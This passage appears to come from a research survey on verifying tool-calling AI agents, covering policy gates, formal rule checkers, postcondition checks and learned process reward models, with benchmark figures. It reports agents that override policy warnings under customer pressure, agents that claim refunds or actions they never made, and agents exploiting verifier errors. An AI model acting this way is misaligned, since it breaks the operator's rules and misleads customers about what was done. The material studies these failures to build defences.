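Success rose in ten of the twelve comparisons and fell slightly in two. The gains were largest for Qwen3-Thinking, and on the corrected tasks the two stronger agents gained much less. In a separate test with Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected airline tasks, confirmation alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.7%, reminders alone to 68.0%, and both together to 78.7%. On retail tasks, each worked better alone (about 81%) than both did together (77.7%). Retrieval may account for part of these gains. The researchers say they used it in every setting, but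 the retail baseline score is identical to the plain agent's.

The results suggest that extra care before write actions is worthwhile. They are less informative about action verifiers, because SABER leaves the decision to the customer. The simulated customer knows the purpose of the task, so asking for confirmation gives the agent information it can't get from the policy. τ-bench's policy already requires this confirmation, so some of the improvement may come from making agents follow a rule they had been skipping. The main experiments don't test the same safeguard on randomly chosen steps, which would show how much the focus on write actions contributes.

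### Preventing harm

A model that solves mathematics problems can write fifty solutions and submit the best. Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) point out in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* that an agent cannot make several payments and keep only the correct one, so it has to choose before it acts. They therefore trained a model to predict whether a tool call would succeed. Its predictions were right 93.6% of the time, although its own calls succeeded only 73% of the time.

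Those two figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that judging is much easier than acting. A predictor that always answered "success" would also have been right more than 70% of the time. The test also used only single requests, with no long conversation before them. It still shows that a model can spot many of its own bad calls without carrying them out.

Early mistakes are especially harmful. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that an irreversible action near the start of a task limits later corrections, as when Mia Li's agent cancels her old booking before it looks for a new seat.

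Some damage is also hard to see afterwards. In a second experiment, Althoubi applied edits to program files that had changed slightly since the agent read them. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that referred to line numbers altered the wrong place in 99.1% of trials and produced no error message. Edits that quoted the exact text they were replacing never did this, because they failed with an error if that text was missing. A final test would reveal the damage only if it covered the affected lines.

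In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue instead that people often find it much easier to judge an action after seeing its result. Working out what code will do is notoriously difficult, but looking at the file it produced may take seconds. In their system, the agent acts first and the user can then undo the result. If an action can't be undone, the user limits the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an assistant read email but not send it.

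This approach suits drafts, files and databases that the user controls, where Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration are easiest to meet. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a system with full access to a database can restore it, while one that uses an email service may have to save its own copy of a message before deleting it. Limiting the damage is in effect a crude action check, since the system refuses every attempt to send an email, whatever its content.

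If Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is roughly right, users could undo most tool calls, and Patil and colleagues' approach might cover most of an agent's work. The case for checking in advance is strongest for calls that can't be undone, which include much of what an airline or a bank would ask an agent to do.

### Failing without a bad action

The main objection to relying on action checks is that a run can fail without containing a bad action. The simplest example is an agent that does nothing, which a perfect action verifier would never flag because it breaks no prohibition.

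An outcome check should catch an idle agent, but τ-bench's check misses it on some tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It passes because the correct response in those tasks is to leave the database unchanged, and the benchmark doesn't require the agent to tell the customer anything in particular. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a slightly lower retail figure of 5 out of 115 tasks.

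Working agents leave things undone too. *Lost in the Request* (2026) changed the wording of requests to office and email agents while keeping the tasks the same. When the wording became more formal, the share of office tasks on which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, and accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points. Unsupported actions did not increase correspondingly, so a verifier that checked only for bad actions would have detected almost none of this decline.

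Im separates the two failures by asking whether the task required a write action and whether one occurred. A write that should not have happened is a "premature commitment", and a required write that never happened is a "missed action". The benchmark's annotations show whether a write was required. A live service would have to infer this from the conversation, which can be as difficult as the original task.

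Broken promises are a less obvious form of omission. Suppose a customer has returned a faulty $40 kettle. The agent opens the order, finds that a refund is due and writes, "I'll refund the $40 to your card." The customer leaves, and the agent never calls the refund tool. The lookup was correct, and the promise was acceptable when the agent made it because the refund could have been its next action. A comparison with the goal database would catch the failure because the refund is missing.

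An action verifier could catch this case if it tracked the agent's unfulfilled promises and blocked the agent from closing the conversation while any remained. If the customer leaves first, the verifier can only raise an alarm, much like Basin and colleagues' monitor when the clock ticks. Tracking promises also wouldn't help a customer who was entitled to a refund the agent never mentioned.

A verifier can check a claim such as "I've refunded the $40" more easily than a promise, because the claim is already true or false when the agent makes it, and the record of tool calls shows which. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), four open-weight models handled requests without any tools for following up. Of their replies, 37.2% promised something the model could not deliver, and 8.7% claimed an action that had never happened. The problem also occurs in agents that have tools. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026),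 a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, a cautious review of 1,290 failed criteria found at least 27 clear mismatches between an agent's words and its tool records, across 10 of the 11 agents.

Harm can also come from combining actions that are each acceptable on their own. In one of Wu and Gong's cases, a user asks an agent to read a document that business partners may see, read a confidential quarterly report, and email a partner a summary of both. The agent is allowed to read both files and to email partners, so the email is a leak only because of what the agent read earlier.

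A verifier that examines each call separately will miss this, but one that remembers earlier calls can catch it. Schneider describes a monitor for the rule "no sending after reading a file". It starts in a state that permits messages, and when the program reads a file, it switches to a state that blocks every later attempt to send. Several recent systems apply the same idea to AI agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents one that can require authentication before access to data, while *VIGIL* (2026) and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) present others that check rules over the whole sequence of calls.

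A monitor that remembers earlier actions can raise false alarms. Schneider's rule, for example, blocks harmless messages along with leaks. He also explains why no monitor can enforce the exact policy "reveal nothing about the file". Whether a message reveals something depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only one run, so it has to enforce a stricter rule. Someone also has to anticipate the dangerous combination of actions and list every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

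Checking the final database would not solve this problem either, because a leaked report leaves no trace there. An outcome check would have to detect the leak from the full run, including the messages. Outcome checks have a clear advantage for two of the three kinds of failure, idleness and broken promises. Catching harmful combinations mainly requires a verifier that keeps track of earlier actions.

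### The cost of repeated checks

An outcome check judges a run once, but an action verifier may judge it dozens of times, and each verdict is another chance of a false alarm. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a verifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable actions, that its errors are independent, and that an agent takes 12 steps, all of them acceptable. The chance of at least one false alarm is

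1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If the verifier checks only the two write actions among those steps, the chance is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

False alarms accumulate as more actions are checked, which is a strong practical reason to concentrate on write actions and does not depend on SABER's regression. At the 10% false-alarm rate of Althoubi's full command verifier, 72% of 12-command runs would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers this percentage. Althoubi's, for example, involved only 95 of 482 programs, so an agent that avoided those programs would trigger none.

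Precision also falls when bad actions are rare, as in the earlier example of 200 actions. Suppose agents propose 1,000 write actions, of which 2% are bad, and the verifier catches 90% of the bad ones and, as before, wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Number of actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad write actions | 20 | 18 |
| Acceptable write actions | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half the alarms to be correct.

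Published precision can hide this problem when a test contains an unrealistically high share of bad actions. In Althoubi's test, four-fifths of the commands were invalid, and the full verifier's precision was 97.5%. If only 2% of an agent's commands were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 16%.

Whether a precision of 27% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. In the illustration, the verifier raises 49 false alarms and catches 18 bad actions, so it is worth using only if the average bad action does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. That threshold is easy to meet if an alarm only prompts the agent to ask, "Shall I cancel this booking?", but much harder to meet if it leads the agent to refuse a cancellation that the customer was entitled to.

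Althoubi's proposed design blocks any command that fails the syntax or program check, neither of which raised false alarms. If the verifier flags only an option, the agent gets a warning and can reconsider or go ahead. The warning appears for 7% of valid commands once the verifier stops judging the most ambiguous type of option.

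## Rule-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier for tool calls usually sits between the agent and the company's software, and many papers call it a gate. It handles each call in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It reads the name of the tool and the arguments.
3. It looks up the current state of the records that the call would change.
4. It consults facts recorded earlier in the run, such as whether the customer has agreed.
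5. It allows the call, or blocks it and returns a reason to the agent.

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are a simple example. Before a write action, they read the same database the agent can read and compare the proposed call with an explicitly coded rule. They don't change records, call another model or have access to the benchmark's answers.

The fourth step requires deciding what counts as a fact. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts only tool results and the customer's own messages. If the agent writes that the customer has approved a change, the gate ignores the claim.

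### The cancellation rule as a program

The airline policy's main conditions for cancelling a booking fit into a few lines:

```
check cancel_reservation(id):
    r = reservation with this id
    if r cannot be found:             block "no such reservation"
    if any flight in r has departed:  block "transfer to a human agent"
```

    eligible = booked within the last 24 hours
               or the airline cancelled the flight
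               or the cabin is business
               or (r has insurance and it covers the reason)

    if not eligible:                  block "no ground for cancelling"
    if no unused consent for this:    block "ask the customer first"
    mark the consent as used
    allow
```

At 15:00 on 15 May, Mia Li's agent calls cancel_reservation on JK9O19. The gate finds the reservation, and none of its flights has departed. She booked it 21 hours ago, so the first ground applies and the other three don't matter. She has agreed to the cancellation, so the gate marks her consent as used and allows the call. If the agent had called the tool before asking her, the gate would have blocked the call at the last test.

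At 18:30, the booking is 24.5 hours old and the cabin is basic economy. The gate therefore blocks the call, even if she has agreed, unless the airline has cancelled the flight or insurance covers her reason.

Most of these tests compare a database field with a fixed value, but two depend on free text. To determine whether insurance covers the customer's reason, or whether "I suppose so" counts as consent, the gate needs a list of phrases, a language model or a button for the customer to press. The code's verdict can therefore still depend on an interpretation of the conversation that may be wrong.

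Even the rule about departed flights is open to dispute. Under the policy, the agent cannot help once the customer has flown part of the trip, and Yu and colleagues' gate blocks cancellations in that case. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) removed the same test from its gate because some of the benchmark's reference solutions cancel such bookings.

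A developer must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. If the gate has no record of the relevant fact, a prohibition such as "block if the cabin is basic economy" lets the call through, while a precondition such as "block until the customer agrees" stops it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for rules about consent and authorisation.

### Arguments, records and history

The simplest rules check only the call's arguments. For example, the airline allows at most five passengers on a reservation, so the gate counts the names. Such rules also catch misspelled tool names and missing fields.

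Checking other rules requires the current records. For example, a gate has to look up a reservation's cabin, or whether a retail order has been delivered. It may also need to check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

The most demanding rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. Has the customer logged in? Did the agent look up this reservation before changing it? Has it already made the one exchange that the policy permits? Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, express these rules with three operators:

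- PREVIOUS: the condition held at the last relevant event.
- ONCE: a matching event has happened at some point.
- SINCE: a condition has held continuously since a certain event.

Each operator can apply to a limited period or to a particular customer or order. If a rule isn't restricted to a particular order, looking up one order could satisfy a requirement to look up another.

Designers must also decide how long a customer's consent lasts. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline runs, the customer agreed to a booking, but the first call failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the agent's retry because the first call had used up the consent, so the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved. *LeanGuard* ties consent to the exact action, its arguments and the state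 of the records, which would also detect such a difference, but it too allows each consent to be used only once.

A gate can also check a whole plan before the agent makes its first call. *Soteria* (2026) uses an automated verifier to check that every call in a plan meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck partway through, and that every path through it complies with the policy. When the verifier checks a step, it takes the guaranteed result of the previous step as given.

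### Checking the effect afterwards

A postcondition check runs after the tool and tests whether the call had its intended effect. For example, after a cancellation it might test whether JK9O19 has the status "cancelled" and whether the database contains the refund. This helps when the software's reply is missing or unreliable.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, the check returns one of three results. "True" means the call's effect is present, so the agent should not repeat the call. "False" means the effect is absent, so a retry is reasonable. "Unknown" means the evidence is inconclusive, perhaps because one copy of the database lacks updates already made to another, so the system waits and checks again.

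The condition has to cover the whole effect. For a new row in an invoice table, the paper uses

C = (the row exists) and (its invoice number is correct) and (its amount is correct)

A check that tested only for the row's existence would accept a half-written record.

The researchers simulated unreliable software and compared an agent that checked before retrying with one that retried at once, using 25 runs in each setting. At the highest fault rate, checking first cut the share of runs with a duplicated action from 72% to 20% on a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the welcome-message task rose from 64% to 100%. However, the researchers had instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking, so the gain over an ordinary agent could be smaller.

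A separate test suggests that the check contributed more than the retry. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and duplicated actions in 20%, while one that could also retry succeeded in about 72% and duplicated actions in 28%. If the check reads old data, it can return "false" for an action that already succeeded, and a retry then duplicates that action.

The published procedure runs the check only when the tool's reply is ambiguous, so it accepts a half-written record if the software reports success. Running the check after every write would catch this error but require an extra lookup each time.

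A postcondition check does not determine whether the agent was allowed to act. If the agent had cancelled JK9O19 at 18:30 without a valid reason, the check would still have returned "true".

### Compiling a written policy with NOMOS

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written gates raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. But someone has to write each rule and revise it when the policy changes. Several groups have tried to automate this work. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns policy documents into guard code for each tool. *NOMOS* is particularly informative because Yu and colleagues counted what went wrong.

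The compiler makes four passes over the policy. The first splits the document into clauses. In the second, a language model reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It does this five times because its answers vary. The third pass checks the proposals with ordinary code, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps only those that win a majority vote across the five attempts. The last pass writes a report of every repair and rejection and lists the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

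For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition on update_reservation_flights when the condition cabin_is_basic_economy is true. The language model chooses the condition from a fixed list of 34 across three domains, rather than writing the code that tests the cabin. People have to prepare the list, along with tables showing which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. The compiler connects sentences, conditions and tools automatically, but a programmer still has to add any new kind of condition a policy needs.

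The third pass found the following structural defects in the proposed rules.

| Defect | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read actions | 5 | 0 |
| The rule needs an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
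| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The first defect is the most damaging. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could have proceeded. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. In the airline domain, it similarly repaired rules that would have required the customer's permission to look up a flight's status.

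Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained, mostly because the five attempts produced duplicates. The vote removed just three airline proposals and one retail proposal.

Yu and colleagues tested the third pass by extracting a fresh set of proposals with all the checks switched off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of 14 in the airline domain and 3 of 5 in retail could not work. With the checks on, every rule could work, but this is close to guaranteed because the test for a working rule covers the same faults as the checks. The checks were still needed with a stronger language model, which proposed six rules that read nonexistent arguments and one that would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer logged in, although the airline domain has no login tool.

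These checks can't detect a rule that works as written but reverses the policy's meaning. The telecom policy tells the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment. During development, the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill *was* overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over old runs of an agent without a gate. In successful runs, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay needs recorded runs but no language model, and it flags a rule only if the rule would have blocked at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs.

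### Fewer violations and fewer writes

Yu and colleagues then tested the compiled rules with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model as the agent. They counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, because measuring the gate with its own rules would have been circular.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
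| Write calls that reached the software | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Violations under a looser reading of consent | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The third row depends on an ambiguity in the policy, which could require a separate "yes" for each write or let a customer approve several announced changes at once. Under the second, looser reading, nearly half of the airline violations no longer count as violations, even without the gate.

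The choice of reading also affects how many acceptable writes the gate appears to remove. Under the strict reading, the airline agent made 119 acceptable writes without the gate and 113 with it, so almost all the writes the gate removed were violations. Under the looser reading, acceptable writes fell from about 223 to 113, so the gate removed many acceptable writes as well as violations. Some of those acceptable writes may have been unnecessary, since task success didn't fall.

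The gain in average airline success is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 18.0. Consistency improved more clearly, with pass^4 rising from 21.2% to 34.4% and the interval for that gain running from 0.8 to 25.6 points. The small drop in retail success could easily be due to chance.

Part of the airline improvement probably comes from the agent making fewer writes. Zhang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their version of τ²-Bench as requiring no write. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama-3.3-70B, the gate cut the agent's writes from 413 to 28 over 250 runs, and success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs contained no write. Refusing a forbidden request is the right result in such tasks, so the gain is real. But it is weak evidence that the gate helps an agent complete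 the changes customers are entitled to, and *POLAR* showed that nearly indiscriminate refusal can also raise airline scores.

This objection applies less to the retail results because the agent made almost as many writes with the gate as without it. The share of runs that succeeded without breaking any of the measured rules rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Under the looser reading of consent, there was no clear change (47.1% to 47.8%).

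The compiled rules also missed parts of the policy. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, including the one on where refunds may go. The compiler extracted proposals from only 6 of the 8 airline policy sections and 8 of the 12 retail policy sections.

One of the airline rules was also too broad. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy booking but allows a cabin upgrade on the same flights. Both changes use update_reservation_flights, so the compiled rule also blocked the upgrade. Yu and colleagues found four such false alarms in a sample of refusals. Their hand-written rules had agreed with all 228 airline refusals in a replay, but only because whoever wrote them had made the same mistake. The replay over old runs didn't reveal the error either.

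### Blocking, warning or showing the facts

Zhang and colleagues used a similar gate to test how forcefully rules need to be enforced. A language model, Qwen3-235B, turned the airline policy into 16 rules, which gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. The same model then played both the agent and the customer in two attempts at each of the 50 airline tasks. Its prompt always contained the full policy.

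In one setting, the agent also saw the relevant facts after each lookup, including which rules already prohibited a change. In another, the system blocked a forbidden call the first time and warned the agent, but carried out the call if the agent repeated it. In the last setting, the system always blocked forbidden calls.

| Setting | Success | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Runs with a wrong write | Rule-breaking writes carried out |
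|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | – | 54% | 26 |
| Relevant facts shown | 52% | +13 (+1 to +25) | 38% | 4 |
| Warning | 49% | +10 (+1 to +19) | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | +15 (+4 to +26) | 35% | 0 |

A "wrong write" here is a write that is not in the reference solution. The gate reduced the share of runs with a wrong write by 19 percentage points (interval 8 to 30).

The gate blocked 33 calls in 24 of the 100 runs: 14 ineligible cancellations, 8 compensation payments of the wrong amount, 6 changes to basic-economy bookings, 4 changes to the start or end of a trip, 2 breaches of the limit on travel certificates, 2 changes to flights already flown and 1 removal of a checked bag. Four calls broke two rules each, so the counts total 37. In one run, the customer confirmed a cancellation that met none of the policy's grounds. After the gate blocked it, the agent explained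 each ground to the customer, and the run succeeded.

The three settings with rules had success rates too close to rank, so most of the benefit may come from showing the agent the relevant rule at the right moment. The settings differed more clearly in how many forbidden writes got through. Agents overrode eight warnings, often under pressure from the simulated customer. When one customer mentioned a promise from a colleague, the agent replied that it would "proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture". A company that can't tolerate such exceptions needs the gate, while one that worries more about false alarms might prefer the warning.

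With a different agent, Qwen3.6-35B, the gate made no clear difference. Success went from 73.0% to 75.5%, and the interval for the change ran from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 10. Without a gate, this agent broke one of the rules in 7 of 200 runs, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger model. Its wrong writes mostly involved the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details in a call that the policy allowed. A rule about eligibility can't catch these errors, because the database doesn't show which of two permitted flights the customer wanted.

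### LeanGuard

Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The result was 45 rules for the 43 agent tools in the retail, airline and telecom domains. In each domain, one rule permits the use of the domain's tools, one checks the format of each call, and the rest are further requirements. *LeanGuard* also supports outright prohibitions, although these three policies don't use any. The guard combines the rules as follows:

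allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no rule produced an error)

The last condition deals with missing data. Suppose a rule lets a customer change an order that is not yet delivered, and the order's status is missing. A program that checks only whether the status is "delivered" might allow the change. *LeanGuard* treats the missing status as an error and blocks the call.

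The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it, they carried out none. This is what the design should guarantee, since the same rules define what is forbidden. The more informative result is the effect on task success:

| Setting | Retail | Airline | Telecom | All tasks |
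|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 73.9% | 68.8% | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Guard, no reason given | 65.3% | 68.0% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
| Guard, with reason | 66.0% | 71.2% | 75.8% | 70.9% |

The overall drop was statistically significant when agents received no reason for a block, but the smaller drop when they received one was not. Giving a reason also helped agents correct themselves: they met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 48 of 526 blocked cases, compared with 34 of 620 without a reason. Both shares are low, although some of the blocked actions were ones the agent should never have completed.

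Across the two settings with a guard, *LeanGuard* stopped 1,702 calls in 2,780 runs, far more than would be expected from the 33 forbidden writes counted in unguarded runs. Many of the stopped calls would have done no damage. In 534 cases, the agent tried to use a tool it had no permit for, usually one that belonged to the telecom customer's own phone. The count of 33 is also too low, because the researchers couldn't check consent when they replayed the unguarded runs.

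Some of the stops look like false alarms. Two rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 calls broke only those rules. Nearly all of them involved a limit of one modification per retail order, which may help explain why success fell only in retail. Another 72 calls failed because of faults in the software that connected the guard to the benchmark, mostly in how it handled the precision of prices. Such faults can block a valid call even if every rule is right.

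Because the rules are written in a formal language, a program can also search for a corrected call that satisfies them. Sankar and colleagues tried this on the 252 calls that were blocked because of an argument's value, and found a valid correction for 88, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search only after the agent's runs had ended, so its effect on task success is unknown.

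### Datalog and solvers

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks an agent's calls against policies written in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog program starts with a list of facts and applies its rules until nothing new follows. With a finite list of facts, this always ends in a definite answer. FORGE blocks a call if "Deny" follows from the facts, even if "Allow" also follows. If only "Allow" follows, FORGE allows the call. If neither follows, it uses a default that the company has chosen.

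One of their airline rules denies a cancellation if the customer has given a certain kind of reason, the agent has retrieved the reservation, and the facts don't establish that the policy allows the cancellation. If the agent never retrieved the reservation, this rule doesn't apply, so another rule must require the lookup. A missing fact can therefore keep a prohibition from applying, even in a carefully defined language.

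FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Datalog rules can follow these links through any number of steps, so they can forbid emailing a partner anything that depends on a confidential report. The record includes every possible influence, which can lead to false alarms.

On τ²-Bench, Palumbo and colleagues used three stronger agents: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The typical check took less than a millisecond. The airline gain suggests that explicit rules help strong models as well as small or weak ones.

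*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) instead uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. People translate the policy into such conditions with a language model's help, and the solver checks every call against them. This suits rules that combine several quantities, such as refund limits and payment balances, because whoever writes the conditions doesn't have to specify how to check them. Ordinary code is enough for a rule like the cancellation example, which needs only a few comparisons.

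### What a proof covers

Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever *LeanGuard* allows a call, the call satisfies the formal meaning of its rules. The proof covers every possible history of events, which no set of tests could do. It rules out bugs such as one that makes SINCE check the wrong event.

The proof assumes that the guard reads the true state of the database, that the agent cannot bypass the guard, and that the records of consent are correct. In the benchmark runs, a language model produced those records from the conversation, and the researchers found that some of them were wrong. Palumbo and colleagues state similar limits for FORGE, whose guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts.

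The proof also does not show that the rules match the company's policy. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then a verifier in Lean, and then a proof that the two are consistent. If the model misreads the policy when it writes the specification, the proof can succeed for a verifier that enforces the wrong rule. A proof could likewise confirm that Yu and colleagues' basic-economy rule blocks every call it was written to block, including the cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

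Finding such mistakes requires testing the rules on cases whose correct verdicts are already known. Zhang and colleagues ran their rules on the 49 writes in the benchmark's reference solutions, and the rules blocked none of them. But when a model compiled the same policy again, using an earlier version of their list of conditions, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. The researchers traced the difference mainly to the model's stricter version of the basic-economy rules, not to the list. A company that recompiles its rules whenever its policy changes would therefore need to repeat these tests each time.

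## Learned verifiers

A rule can't determine which of two permitted flights a customer wanted, and it needs help to determine whether "I suppose so" counts as consent. A learned verifier can attempt such judgments because it takes the conversation or the screen as input and predicts a verdict. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this approach with checks run by a program. A process reward model only predicts whether a step is right, the basis for its predictions is hard to inspect, and an agent may learn to exploit its mistakes.

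The simplest learned verifier is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. Fan and colleagues, for example, give the model a complete run and the tool definitions, explain what counts as a good, neutral or bad step, and ask it to label each step and give reasons. This needs no training, and changing the definition of a bad step only requires editing the prompt.

A process reward model scores each step, so it can rank several proposed actions. The model can be small enough to run with little compute, but someone has to supply the training labels.

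A classifier blocks an action when the probability that the action is bad reaches a set threshold. A prompted model or a trained one can produce this probability.

### Where the labels come from

Human labels are the usual standard, but people often disagree about single actions. Rosset and colleagues found that their verifier agreed with humans consistently less about an agent's conduct than about the outcome, which they attribute to conduct being more subjective to judge. Labelling is also slow, and most of the labelled steps are good ones. In *SeekJudge* (2026), people labelled about 5,000 steps from 278 computer tasks and found only about 500 errors. Because errors are so rare, the paper reports F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

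Estimating Q from repeated rollouts, as described earlier, avoids human labelling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a version that labels each step with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 75%, the estimate is typically off by about 15 percentage points. The label also depends on the model that continues the run, since a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step.

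In mathematics, verifiers trained on such labels have been poor at finding errors. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that one such verifier had an average F1 of 27.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. For agents that use tools, *SCI-PRM* (2026) adds a separate check. It runs each tool call to see whether the call works, then has a model judge the choice of tool, the arguments and the use of the result during the continuations.

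A stronger model can also label the steps directly. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled steps in data analysis as good, neutral or bad, and agreed with people on 86 of 100 spot checks. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 78% and 92%. A verifier trained on these labels will also tend to learn the labelling model's systematic mistakes.

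A preference pair contains two actions for the same situation, with one marked as better. Comparing two actions is often easier than scoring one. But the better action may still be unacceptable, so the pairs alone don't show where to set a threshold for blocking actions.

An easy way to produce pairs is to take a correct run and treat any different action as the worse one. This has the same flaw as matching against a reference solution, because the different action may be equally good.

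### Web-Shepherd

*WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a process reward model for web agents. The model first turns the user's request into a checklist of intermediate goals. These are deliberately broad, such as "filter the results", so an agent can apply the filters in any order.

When the agent proposes an action, Web-Shepherd reads the checklist and the current page, writes brief feedback, and answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for each goal. If o is the page, a is the action and L is the number of goals, the score is

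r(o, a) = (1/L) × the sum over all goals of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

The probabilities come from the model's own predictions for the answer words, and the final score can average several responses.

Suppose Mia Li's request produces four goals: open the reservation, cancel it, find a flight to San Francisco and book it. The agent has opened the reservation and proposes to click "Cancel booking". With invented probabilities, the first goal gets 1, the second gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, and the others get 0, so the click scores 1.55 / 4, or about 0.39. If scrolling down would earn only 0.05 on the second goal, it would score about 0.26 overall, so the agent should click.

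The click could get an equally high score at 18:30, when the airline's policy forbids the cancellation, because the checklist comes from the customer's request. The score measures progress towards her goal, and the method does not ensure that it also reflects the company's rules.

The training data contain about 40,000 preference pairs. Trained annotators wrote web tasks and recorded how to complete them, and ten reviewers removed vague instructions and runs that nobody could reproduce. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction and the recorded run. At each step, several models then proposed five actions, and Kim and colleagues kept those that differed from the annotator's action as "rejected" actions. Some of these would also have worked. For example, an agent can type "Sony Camera" straight into a search box or click on the box first. The researchers used rules to filter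 out such cases, but some mislabelled pairs probably remain.

At each step of the test, the verifier ranked the correct action alongside four rejected ones. The table shows the share of runs in which it ranked the correct action first at every step. All four verifiers used a checklist and read the pages as text. WebArena and Mind2Web are collections of web tasks.

| Verifier | WebArena | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new websites | Mind2Web, new domains |
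|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0% | 5.0% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 60.0% | 55.0% | 43.6% | 47.1% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 85.0% | 57.5% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

A single wrong ranking fails the whole run, so a verifier that was right at 90% of steps would pass only about two-thirds of four-step runs. The WebArena results are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test had only 20 runs and that 85% means 17 of them. The paper's introduction compares this 85% with 5% for GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o mini got 15% when it had a checklist and no screenshots.

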